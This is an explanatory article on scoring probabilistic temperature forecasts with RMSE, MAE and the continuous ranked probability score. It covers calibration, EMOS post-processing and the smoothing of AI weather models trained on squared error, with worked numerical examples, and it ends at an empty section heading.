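# Evaluating probabilistic temperature forecasts with RMSE, MAE and the continuous ranked probability score

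## Temperature forecasts as probability distributions

A probabilistic temperature forecast gives the probabilities of all the temperatures that might occur at one place and time, which meteorologists call the predictive distribution. Weather services issue such forecasts because small errors in measurements of the atmosphere grow over a few days, so nobody can know next week's temperature exactly. Many users also care more about the chance of events like a frost or a dangerously hot afternoon than about a single best guess.

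A probabilistic regression model maps inputs to a probability distribution instead of a single number. *NGBoost* (Duan, Avati and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with tomorrow's weather. An ordinary regression model might predict 16 °C, but this doesn't give the probability of a temperature between 18 and 20 °C. A probabilistic model gives the probability for that range or any other.

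Three scores are commonly used to evaluate a forecast once the temperature is known: the root mean squared error (RMSE), the mean absolute error (MAE) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). RMSE and MAE are calculated from one number taken from the distribution, while the CRPS is calculated from the whole distribution. A model can therefore have the lowest RMSE in a group and still have a worse CRPS than another model.

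### One forecast and one observation

A forecast for noon tomorrow might be a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The mean is the average of the possible temperatures, each weighted by its probability. The standard deviation, which forecasters call the spread, measures how far the temperature typically falls from the mean. In a normal distribution, about 68% of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the mean, here between 18 and 22 °C.

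The cumulative distribution function gives, for each temperature, the probability that the outcome will be at or below it. For this forecast it is 0.16 at 18 °C, 0.5 at 20 °C and 0.93 at 23 °C. A quantile is the temperature that corresponds to a given cumulative probability. The 0.9 quantile is 22.6 °C, because the forecast gives a 90% chance that the outcome will be at or below it. The median is the 0.5 quantile.

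The mean and median are both 20 °C here, but they differ when a distribution is skewed. Suppose there is a 70% chance that fog will keep a valley at 12 °C and a 30% chance that the fog will clear and the valley will warm to 18 °C. The median is 12 °C, while the mean is 13.8 °C, a temperature that has zero probability in this forecast.

Now suppose that the thermometer at noon reads 23 °C. The point forecast was 20 °C, so the absolute error is 3 °C and the squared error is 9. Nothing else about the forecast enters the calculation. Had the standard deviation been 0.5 °C or 5 °C, both errors would have come out the same, although the three forecasts make very different statements about the day:

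| Standard deviation | Chance of 23 °C or more | Chance of 25 °C or more | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | about one in a billion | practically zero | 3 °C | 9 |
| 2 °C | 6.7% | 0.6% | 3 °C | 9 |
| 5 °C | 27% | 16% | 3 °C | 9 |

The narrowest forecast gives almost no probability to a temperature as high as 23 °C. Anyone who relied on it, such as a grid operator, would have been unprepared, but the point errors don't reflect this. A single reading isn't enough to determine which spread is right. Even if the standard deviation of 2 °C is exactly correct, the temperature will reach 23 °C on about one such day in fifteen. All the scores are therefore averages over many forecasts.

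### The three scores

For n forecasts, with yᵢ the observed temperature, mᵢ the predictive mean and qᵢ the predictive median in case i:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − mᵢ)² ]

MAE = (1/n) Σᵢ |yᵢ − qᵢ|

RMSE and MAE are both expressed in degrees. They use different summaries of the distribution because the mean minimises RMSE and the median minimises MAE, as Lakatos (2026) notes in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*. From here on, RMSE refers to the predictive mean and MAE to the predictive median, unless a study did something else. The choice matters for the foggy valley, but not for a symmetric distribution, where the mean and median are equal.

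The CRPS compares the forecast's cumulative distribution function, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as temperature increases, with a step function that is 0 below the observed temperature and 1 from there upwards. It is the squared difference between the two, integrated over all temperatures, and lower is better. The score is large if the curve is in the wrong place, and also if it rises too gently, even when its middle is exactly right. The spread therefore affects the CRPS, but it affects RMSE and MAE only if the mean or median changes too.

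### Where predictive distributions come from

Most temperature distributions begin with an ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same place and time. In a physics-based ensemble, a weather centre runs a numerical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions. It treats the resulting forecasts, called members, as a sample of what could happen. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best-known ensembles. ECMWF's *TIGGE at 20* (2026) describes an archive of ensembles from 13 centres, which use different models and represent uncertainty in different ways.

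AI ensembles replace the physical model with a neural network trained on past weather. ECMWF put one, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025) and moved to its second version on 12 May 2026. It produces 51 forecasts and runs alongside the physics-based system. The forecasts differ because ECMWF introduces random noise inside the network. Other designs include WeatherGen, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a weather forecast step by step, and WeatherNext2, which its developers trained directly on the CRPS. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) evaluates both.

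Raw ensembles often run too warm or too cold at a given station, and their members often lie too close together. Post-processing is the statistical repair. Demaeyer, Bhend and colleagues, in *The EUPPBench postprocessing benchmark dataset v1.0*, describe it as learning about a forecast's deficiencies from past forecasts and observations, then using that knowledge to correct future forecasts. The standard method is ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced. It turns m members X₁, …, Xₘ with variance S² into a normal distribution with

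mean = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₘXₘ

variance = c + dS²

where c and d can't be negative. The mean is a weighted average of the members with a correction for bias. The variance has a fixed part, c, and a part that grows when the members disagree. To find the coefficients, Gneiting and colleagues minimised the average CRPS over the 40 most recent days with data.

Such a regression could have produced the forecast of 20 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. Suppose the members average 21 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and fitting to past errors gives a = −1, equal weights that sum to 1, c = 3 and d = 1. EMOS then removes a warm bias of 1 °C, giving a mean of 21 − 1 = 20 °C. The variance becomes 3 + 1 × 1² = 4, which doubles the standard deviation to 2 °C.

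If the members' disagreement carries no information about the size of the error, the fitted d falls to about zero and the forecast has the same spread every day. In an example from Gneiting and colleagues, for air pressure at Hope Airport in British Columbia, the fit gave c = 5.74 and d = 0.00.

Where an ensemble's members are interchangeable, a simpler version uses only their average f̄ and standard deviation S. Lakatos gives it for ECMWF's 50 members as

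mean = a + b²f̄

standard deviation = c² + d²S

The squares prevent the ensemble weight and both parts of the spread from being negative. This version is linear in the standard deviation, while the 2005 version is linear in the variance, so their coefficients are not interchangeable.

EMOS is hard to extend to dozens of inputs. A distributional regression network is a neural network that takes any inputs the modeller thinks useful, such as a station's altitude or the forecast cloud cover, and outputs the parameters of a distribution, for temperature usually a mean and a standard deviation. Rasp and Lerch (2018) brought the approach to weather forecasting in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, a study of temperature at German stations. A more complex network has more weights to fit and needs a larger training set, as *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based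 parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) points out.

Three further kinds of model turn up in temperature work, with or without a weather ensemble among their inputs.

- Quantile regression estimates chosen quantiles directly, say the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles, and so doesn't have to assume a bell curve or any other shape.
- Boosted trees build a prediction out of many small decision trees, each correcting what the earlier ones got wrong. The usual versions return one number. In NGBoost, Duan and colleagues boost the parameters of a distribution instead, so that for a normal distribution every round adds one tree for the mean and one for the logarithm of the standard deviation.
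- An ensemble of networks consists of several copies of a neural network, each trained from different random starting weights. The modeller pools their outputs, and the pooled distribution widens where the copies disagree. If each copy returns only a single number, the pool leaves out the randomness of the weather itself and will usually be too narrow.

Another way to get a distribution is to take any model that predicts a mean and attach the same error distribution to every forecast. Duan and colleagues object that constant variance is a strong assumption. It is often a poor assumption for temperature, because settled weather is easier to forecast than the arrival of a front.

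### Calibration, sharpness and climatology

A forecaster can state any distribution, so we need a standard for judging whether the stated probabilities are right. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, define a forecast as calibrated if nobody can distinguish the observation from a random draw from the predictive distribution. For example, if a calibrated model gives a 30% chance of more than 25 °C on each of a thousand days, about 300 of those days should be that warm.

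Raw ensembles are often badly calibrated. Five members divide the temperature scale into six slots, four between neighbouring members and two outside. If the members and the observation are all draws from the same distribution, the observation is equally likely to land in any slot, so it should fall within the ensemble's range four times out of six, or 66.7% of the time. Gneiting and colleagues found that the range of a five-member ensemble of two-day temperature forecasts for the Pacific Northwest contained the observation only 28.7% of the time. With EMOS, the 66.7% prediction interval contained 68.6% of the observations.

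Larger and newer physics-based ensembles do better, but their spread is still too small. Wessel and colleagues found that, in 2022 forecasts over land, the spread of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble was 0.65 to 0.7 times as large as it should have been given its errors at short lead times, rising to about 0.88 times at five days. The two AI ensembles they tested were well calibrated without correction. This may not be true of AI ensembles in general, since Lakatos reports that forecasts from ECMWF's AI system, like those from its physics-based one, often have systematic errors and need post-processing.

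Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, so a single striking miss is little evidence about it. Wessel and colleagues show that during the heatwave of 19 July 2022, every member of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from three and a half days earlier was too cool for London. But the observation will exceed every member of a perfectly calibrated 50-member ensemble in about one of every 51 forecasts.

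A forecaster can often achieve calibration just by issuing climatology, the long-run distribution of temperatures at a place for the time of year. Suppose that noon temperatures at a station on 15 July have followed a normal distribution with a mean of 22 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C throughout its records. A forecaster who issues that distribution every 15 July, regardless of current weather, will be calibrated as long as the climate doesn't change. (In a warming climate, a distribution based on past decades will be too cold.) But the forecast is nearly useless to someone deciding on 14 July whether to open a cooling centre, because it is the same before a heatwave as before a cold front.

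Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) quantified this with a simulation in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a "state of the atmosphere" μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and states the true distribution each time. A climatological forecaster knows only the long-run pattern and always states a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which is the variance of μ plus the variance of the outcome around it. Intervals meant to hold 90% of the outcomes held 90.0% for the ideal forecaster and 90.7% for the climatological one, so coverage alone gives no reason to prefer either. But the climatological intervals were 4.65 units wide on average, compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster.

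Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts, not on the observed temperatures. Gneiting and colleagues argue that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions possible "subject to calibration". The condition matters because anyone can make a forecast sharper by shrinking its standard deviation. In the Pacific Northwest, the raw ensemble was much sharper than EMOS, with an average range of 2.55 °C compared with an interval of 5.43 °C, because its spread understated the forecast errors.

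Another forecaster in the same simulation assigns each round at random to one of three students. One student's mean is always half a unit too high, another's is half a unit too low, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. Every forecast is therefore wrong, but the errors nearly cancel over the 10,000 rounds, and the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of the outcomes. Their average width was 3.62 units, wider than the ideal forecaster's, so the weakness is again visible in the sharpness but not in the overall hit rate.

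The drawback of climatology is clearer in real data. For sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest, Gneiting and colleagues fitted one normal distribution to all the observations from the preceding 40 days and used it as a forecast. Its two-thirds interval held 67.0% of the observations, slightly closer to the target than the 65.9% for EMOS. But the interval was 11.8 millibars wide, against 4.7 for EMOS, and the MAE was 4.72 millibars, against 1.97. This climatology was crude because it used a single distribution for the whole region. One built from decades of records for each station and date would probably have been narrower. Gneiting and colleagues left out the climatological results for temperature because differences in season and terrain made that forecast even less competitive.

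## What RMSE and MAE reward

The mean of a forecast distribution minimises RMSE and the median minimises MAE, so a forecaster who reports the wrong one for the metric can score worse than a competitor who knows no more about the weather.

### Why the mean and the median

Suppose that the temperature Y has a distribution with mean μ, and the forecaster must choose a number x. Write the error Y − x as (Y − μ) + (μ − x), square it and average over the distribution. The cross term disappears because Y − μ averages to zero, which leaves

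E(Y − x)² = Var(Y) + (μ − x)²

where E stands for the average and Var(Y) is the variance. The forecaster can't change the variance, and the last term is zero only when x = μ. The mean is therefore the best choice for squared error, and for RMSE too, since taking a square root doesn't change which forecast comes first.

For absolute error, imagine raising x by a tiny amount h. The error grows by h if the temperature turns out below x and shrinks by h if it turns out above, so the expected error changes by

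h × [P(Y < x) − P(Y > x)]

Raising the point forecast x reduces the expected absolute error as long as more than half of the probability lies above x, and lowering it does the same if more than half lies below. The expected absolute error is therefore smallest at the median, where neither change reduces it.

In the foggy valley, with a 70% chance of 12 °C and a 30% chance of 18 °C, the two choices compare like this:

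| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error | Square root of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (median) | 1.80 °C | 10.80 | 3.29 °C |
| 13.8 °C (mean) | 2.52 °C | 7.56 | 2.75 °C |

Two forecasters could hold exactly the same view of the fog and each beat the other on one score.

### Stating the target in advance

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the general rule. A functional is a summary of a distribution, such as its mean or its 0.9 quantile. A scoring function S is consistent for a functional T if, for every distribution F in the class considered, reporting t = T(F) does at least as well on average as reporting any other number x:

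E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y), where Y has distribution F

It is strictly consistent if no number outside T(F) does as well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean and absolute error for the median. (Squared error belongs to a larger family of functions consistent for the mean, of the form φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x) with φ convex. Setting φ(x) = x² gives squared error.)

Forecasts of a quantile are scored with the quantile loss. For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 for a forecast that is 1 °C too low and 0.1 for one that is 1 °C too high. Because the penalty for being too low is nine times as large, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is the temperature that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding. At the 0.5 quantile, the two penalties are equal and the loss is half the absolute error.

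Gneiting argues that nobody can judge a point forecast until someone has named the functional to be reported or disclosed the score. People who ask for a "best prediction" rarely define "best", so one forecaster may report a mean, another a median and a third a cautious high quantile. If the evaluator then picks a score without considering what each forecaster meant to report, the ranking may reflect how well the score matches those choices rather than the forecasters' skill.

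He illustrates this with 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and reports the true mean each day. A "pessimist" reports 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because MAE rewards forecasting the median, and the prices are so skewed that their median is less than half their mean. When a forecaster with the same knowledge as the statistician reports the median instead, the MAE falls to 0.86.

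The forecasters in that example differ in knowledge as well as in target. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) removed the difference in knowledge. They drew 10,000 values of a "weather state" W uniformly between 0 and 10, and for each one drew an outcome from a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers. Its shape parameter was √W, and its scale was W, limited to the range 1 to 6. They then scored four forecasts: W itself, and the mean, median and 0.9 quantile of the outcome given W. If W is 4, for example, these are 4, 8, 6.7 and 15.6.

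Each of these numbers is a strictly increasing function of the others, so anyone who has one of them can work out the rest. The four forecasts carry identical information, but their scores are very different:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE | Quantile loss at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W itself | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 |
| Mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 |
| 0.9 quantile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** |

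Even with outcomes this skewed, the scores of the mean and the median differ by only about 2%, whether measured by RMSE or MAE. The difference should often be smaller for temperature, whose distribution is usually closer to symmetric. But competing weather models can also differ by only a few per cent, so it's worth scoring the mean with RMSE and the median with MAE.

### When a few large misses reverse the order

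RMSE and MAE can also rank models differently when every forecast is symmetric, so that its mean and median coincide. Suppose two models forecast noon temperature on the same ten winter days. Model A is wrong by 2 °C every day. Model B is wrong by 1 °C on nine days and by 7 °C on the tenth, when a cold front arrives early.

| | Absolute errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 °C on all ten days | 2.0 °C | 2.0 °C |
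| Model B | 1 °C on nine days, 7 °C on one | 1.6 °C | 2.4 °C |

Model B has the lower MAE but the higher RMSE. The day of the front accounts for 7 of model B's 16 degrees of absolute error (44%), but for 49 of its 58 units of squared error (84%). If the error that day had been 5 °C instead of 7 °C, model B would have had the lower score on both measures, with an MAE of 1.4 °C and an RMSE of 1.8 °C.

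An identity in *Mean absolute error and root mean square error* shows where the difference comes from:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

For model A the variance of the absolute errors is zero, so RMSE equals MAE. For model B the identity gives 5.8 = 2.56 + 3.24, so this variance accounts for more than half of the mean squared error. Over n cases, RMSE is at least MAE and at most √n times MAE. It reaches the upper limit only if a single case contains all the error.

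Which model is better depends on what errors cost. Model B is cheaper for a heating company whose costs rise roughly in proportion to the error, but model A is probably cheaper if a 7 °C miss means burst pipes or a power shortage.

### The debate over which to prefer

Geoscientists have argued for two decades about whether to use RMSE or MAE. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, called RMSE an inappropriate measure of average error because it mixes the average size of the errors with how much their sizes vary and the square root of the number of errors. In one of their examples, every set of four errors had an MAE of 2.0, but the RMSE ranged from 2.0, when the errors were equal, to 4.0, when all but one were zero.

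Willmott and Matsuura took this further in a later article with Scott Robeson, *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported* (*Eos*, 2017). They argued that squaring may give outliers too much weight, and that RMSE often rises because a study covers a larger area or a longer period and so includes more outliers. In their view, comparing competing models by RMSE "lacks merit", and researchers should report MAE and the sample size instead.

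Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, replied that RMSE is the more appropriate measure when errors follow a normal distribution. They also corrected the claim by Willmott and his colleagues that measures based on squares fail the triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance from a to c can't be longer than the distance through b. The mean squared error does fail it, but its square root, the RMSE, does not.

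Their other reasons were practical. Modellers often want to weight large errors heavily, and doing so tends to bring out differences between models. Squared error is also easier to differentiate than absolute error, which matters when a computer adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the error.

Chai and Draxler also simulated normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. With only four errors, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 across five trials, so examples that small are weak evidence about either score. With 100 or more errors, it was within 5% of the true value, and it stayed at 1.00 as the sample grew to a million. This weakens the complaint about sample size, because RMSE need not grow with √n even though its upper limit does. However, the simulation doesn't show much advantage for RMSE. The MAE settled just as firmly at 0.80, and for normal errors, multiplying the MAE by 1.25 gives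 the standard deviation. Chai and Draxler didn't claim that RMSE is superior overall, and recommended using several measures.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, considers the choice a false dichotomy, and traces the argument over squared and absolute errors back to the eighteenth century. His answer comes from likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data that actually occurred. If the errors e₁, …, eₙ are independent and normal with the same standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the likelihood is

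−n log σ − (n/2) log(2π) − (1/2σ²) Σ eᵢ²

so, for a given σ, the model with the smallest sum of squared errors is the most likely one. If the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, the logarithm is

−n log(2b) − (1/b) Σ |eᵢ|

where b sets the width, and the model with the smallest sum of absolute errors is the most likely. Hodson concludes that Chai and Draxler were right about normal errors but wrong to suggest that MAE suits only uniform ones. Willmott and Matsuura were right that MAE is less sensitive to outliers, though statisticians have better tools for that. He also doubts the habit of printing both scores and leaving the reader to choose. If the evidence strongly favours one error distribution, he argues, the other score is unnecessary and may confuse.

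The disagreement persists. *Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components*, for instance, treats MAE as the preferred measure of average error and attributes the continued use of squared measures partly to inertia.

Temperature forecasts don't fit either of Hodson's two cases well. Errors are larger when fronts pass than in settled weather, so errors pooled over a winter have heavier tails than a normal distribution, even if each day's error is normal. Hodson recommends building a more suitable likelihood in such cases, and a probabilistic regression model already supplies one because it predicts a separate distribution for each day. The choice between RMSE and MAE for evaluating such a model depends mostly on how much large errors should count. Reporting both is reasonable if each is calculated from the right point forecast, since a difference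 between their rankings suggests uneven errors.

### Smoothing under squared-error training

Squared error matters even more when developers use it to train a model. A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, an error measure calculated on past data. Many AI weather models use mean squared error (MSE), the square of RMSE, as their loss. Since the mean minimises squared error, training pushes the model towards forecasting the average of all the weather that could follow from today's conditions.

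The possible outcomes one day ahead are similar, so their average looks like real weather. By ten days ahead they differ widely, and their average may be a temperature that matches none of them, like the 13.8 °C in the foggy valley. On a map, averaging over a front's possible positions turns a sharp temperature boundary into a gradual change.

Meteorologists know a related problem as the double penalty. A forecast that has a storm in the wrong place loses once where the storm is missing and again where it appears by mistake, while a forecast with no storm loses only once. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, show with a short calculation why smoothing is the best response. Suppose that temperature departs from its seasonal average with standard deviation s, and that forecast departures have standard deviation σ and correlation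 ρ with what happens. Then

MSE = σ² + s² − 2ρσs

which is lowest when σ = ρs. If the correlation is 0.5, forecasts should vary only half as much as the weather does.

The station from the climatology example has s = 4 °C in mid-July. The table compares smooth forecasts, with σ = ρs, to realistic ones that vary as much as the actual temperature. In each row with a positive correlation, the two forecasts differ only by a constant factor, so they carry the same information.

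| Correlation with the outcome | Standard deviation of smooth forecasts | RMSE, smooth | RMSE, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.6 °C | 1.74 °C | 1.79 °C |
| 0.5 | 2.0 °C | 3.46 °C | 4.00 °C |
| 0.1 | 0.4 °C | 3.98 °C | 5.37 °C |
| 0 | 0 °C | 4.00 °C | 5.66 °C |

Smoothing barely lowers RMSE when forecasts are accurate, but the reduction becomes large as accuracy falls. At a correlation of 0.5, the realistic forecast has an RMSE no better than that of predicting the seasonal average of 22 °C every time. At zero correlation, its RMSE is √2 times that of the smooth forecast, or about 41% higher.

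Minimising squared error suppresses small features most, because their positions become unpredictable first. According to *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a 50 km error in position produces over a thousand times as much squared error for a thunderstorm-sized feature as for a planet-sized wave of the same amplitude. By the fifth day, typical errors in position exceed about 250 km, and a model that minimises squared error will suppress features of 500 km and smaller.

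Subich and colleagues observed this during the training of GraphCast, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. They measured temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km, about 1.5 km above sea level. After a brief start-up, the strength of the predicted patterns closely matched their correlation with the truth, as the formula implies. When training extended to three-day forecasts, the predicted patterns became weaker at longer lead times.

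They then retrained an existing version of GraphCast with a modified loss that scores the strength of patterns separately from their position. This improved its effective resolution, roughly the finest scale at which the forecast keeps a realistic amount of detail, from 1,250 km to 160 km. The architecture hadn't changed, so the smoothing must have come largely from the original loss.

The effect also appears over much shorter periods. In *GOES-East full-disk AI nowcasting of cloud evolution in observation space* (2026), AI forecasts of cloud had lost more detail after three hours than after one, mainly at scales below 100 km. The amount of detail in a physics-based model's forecasts did not change significantly.

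### Comparing AI and physics-based models by RMSE

A single run of a physics-based model, such as ECMWF's high-resolution forecast (HRES), is meant to produce weather that could actually occur, with fronts and storms at full strength. It therefore resembles the realistic forecasts in the table, while an AI model trained on squared error resembles the smooth ones. *Statistical post-processing yields accurate probabilistic forecasts from Artificial Intelligence weather models* (2025) reports that, after the first few days, ECMWF's AI model had a clear advantage over HRES in squared error for temperature, and that the gap widened with lead time. Smoother forecasts would produce this pattern, but so could a model that represents the atmosphere more accurately, so the gap alone doesn't show that smoothing is the cause.

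Critics object that RMSE favours models trained to minimise it. Olivetti and Messori, quoted by Gneiting and colleagues, say RMSE is then "not a fully independent benchmark". Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* that any model with better single-forecast scores at long lead times gets them by artificially reducing the variance of its forecasts, and so underestimates the chance of unusual weather. When they turned forecasts from GraphCast and a rival AI model into ensembles, GraphCast's lead on RMSE largely disappeared.

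*GraphCast* (2022) tested whether smoothing was the model's only advantage over HRES. It blurred both models' forecasts by the amount that minimised each one's squared error, choosing the filters on data from 2017 and testing them on 2018. Blurring narrowed the gap but rarely changed which model was ahead. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, although it is weaker for temperature near the ground. The filters blurred every location equally, so they couldn't preserve predictable detail along coasts and mountains, which matters a lot for that variable. Near-ground temperature was also one of the exceptions to GraphCast's general lead. Even without blurring, HRES had the lower RMSE at 12 hours, while GraphCast had the lower one at two and ten days.

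A physics-based ensemble offers a simpler comparison because the average of its members is also a smooth estimate of the mean. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), ECMWF's ensemble mean had a lower RMSE than either HRES or the AI model Pangu-Weather from the fourth day onward. The study also recommends checking how much each forecast varies before comparing RMSE across models.

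Whether smoothness is a fault depends on how the forecast is used. *WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for global forecasts, notes that blurry forecasts can score well on RMSE without representing a possible state of the weather, but that average weather is enough for some applications. The smooth forecast suits someone who wants the expected temperature in a town next Thursday, and RMSE is the right score for it. RMSE is a poor guide to which model better simulates heatwaves or fronts.

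Researchers are still working on fairer comparisons. *On the effective resolution of AI weather models* (Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2025) proposes rescaling forecasts to the same level of detail before scoring them. Gneiting and colleagues convert each model's output into distributions and score those with the CRPS. Some developers have also moved away from squared error in training. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes a CRPS loss calculated from two ensemble members at a time.

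### Forecasts that differ only in spread

Even a fair comparison by RMSE or MAE does not measure the spread of the forecasts. Two models with the same mean and median for every forecast get identical scores, however much their distributions otherwise differ.

Suppose that each day's temperature really does follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 °C around a mean that changes from day to day. Three models all know the mean, but they state different standard deviations. Over many days their results would be:

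| Stated standard deviation | RMSE | MAE | Width of 90% interval | Observations inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.6 °C | 3.3 °C | 59% |
| 2 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.6 °C | 6.6 °C | 90% |
| 4 °C | 2.0 °C | 1.6 °C | 13.2 °C | 99.9% |

With the narrowest model, temperatures fall outside the 90% interval on about four days in ten instead of one in ten. The widest model's interval almost always contains the temperature, but it is twice as wide as it needs to be. More data wouldn't help RMSE or MAE separate the three models, because they have the same errors every day. Neither score would change if a model with varying spreads wrongly gave narrow distributions on stormy days and wide ones in settled weather.

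## How the CRPS scores a whole distribution

Unlike RMSE and MAE, the CRPS can separate forecasts that differ only in spread, because it uses the whole cumulative distribution function F. For an observed temperature y,

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ [F(x) − 1{x ≥ y}]² dx

The integral runs over all temperatures x, and 1{x ≥ y} is the observation's step function. The bracket is a difference between two probabilities, so it has no unit. Because dx is in degrees, the score is also in degrees. Some texts reverse the sign. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the CRPS as a reward to maximise, though they note that most users treat it as a penalty.

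### The score as an area

In the first example, the forecast for noon is a normal distribution with a mean of 20 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and the reading is 23 °C. Below 23 °C the step function is 0, so the gap between the two curves is F(x), which is 0.16 at 18 °C, 0.5 at 20 °C and 0.84 at 22 °C. From 23 °C upwards the gap is 1 − F(x), which starts at 0.07 and soon approaches zero. The squared gap, plotted against temperature, rises slowly from about 17 °C, reaches 0.87 just below 23 °C and then drops almost to zero. The area under that graph is the CRPS, here 1.99 °C.

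Without the squaring, the area would equal the average distance between the observation and a random draw from the forecast, and forecasters could lower it by misreporting their beliefs. *Ensemble Verification II* (Leutbecher, 2024) shows the problem with an event whose true probability is 0.4. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), stating 0.4 gives an average penalty of 0.48, while stating 0 gives only 0.40. With squared differences, the average penalties are 0.24 and 0.40, so stating the true probability gives the lower penalty. The same problem occurs with whole distributions. *Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information* (Zamo and Naveau, 2017) proves that an ensemble minimises the unsquared version by placing every member at the median.

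### Distance to the observation, distance between draws

The CRPS corrects the unsquared area by a second term, which a little algebra brings out. Since F² = F − F(1 − F) and (1 − F)² = (1 − F) − F(1 − F), the squared gap always equals the plain gap minus F(1 − F). The plain gap adds up to E|X − y|, the average distance from the observation to a draw X from the forecast. For the other part, take two independent draws X and X′. A temperature x lies between them with probability 2F(x)[1 − F(x)], and adding this over all x gives the average distance between the draws. Therefore

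CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

The first term grows when the forecast is centered far from the observation, and also when it is wide, since some draws then fall far away. The second term offsets part of the increase due to width.

For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, both averages have exact formulas. With z = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ]

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density, the height of the bell curve. Zamo and Naveau credit this formula to the 2005 study that introduced EMOS. In the example, z = 1.5, Φ(z) = 0.9332 and φ(z) = 0.1295, so

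CRPS = 2 × (1.5 × 0.8664 + 0.2590 − 0.5642) = 1.99 °C

The absolute error is 3 °C whatever the spread, but the CRPS changes with it:

| Standard deviation | Average distance from a draw to 23 °C | Half the average distance between draws | CRPS at 23 °C | CRPS if the reading had been 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 3.00 °C | 0.28 °C | 2.72 °C | 0.12 °C |
| 2 °C | 3.12 °C | 1.13 °C | 1.99 °C | 0.47 °C |
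| 5 °C | 4.69 °C | 2.82 °C | 1.87 °C | 1.17 °C |

The widest forecast has the best score at 23 °C and the worst at 20 °C.

Zamo and Naveau list similar formulas for several other distributions, including the gamma distribution and mixtures of normal distributions. Where there is no formula, a computer can draw a large sample from the forecast and average the distances.

### Brier scores at every temperature

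The CRPS can also be read as the Brier score integrated over all possible temperature thresholds, which is closer to how people use forecasts. The Brier score of a yes/no forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. For the event "the temperature is at or below x", the stated probability is F(x) and the outcome is 1{x ≥ y}, so the quantity inside the integral is the Brier score for the threshold x.

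Thresholds 1 °C apart already give a good approximation. These are the ones that matter for the reading of 23 °C:

| Threshold | Stated probability of being at or below it | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 °C | 0.11 | no | 0.011 |
| 18.5 °C | 0.23 | no | 0.051 |
| 19.5 °C | 0.40 | no | 0.161 |
| 20.5 °C | 0.60 | no | 0.358 |
| 21.5 °C | 0.77 | no | 0.598 |
| 22.5 °C | 0.89 | no | 0.800 |
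| 23.5 °C | 0.96 | yes | 0.002 |

With the tiny contributions from thresholds further out, the total is 1.98, against an exact value of 1.99.

Every degree of the scale has the same weight in this sum. A gardener cares about one threshold, 0 °C, and a hospital preparing for heat cares about another, but each threshold contributes little to the CRPS. One model can therefore have a lower CRPS than another and still give worse frost probabilities.

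### Quantile losses at every level

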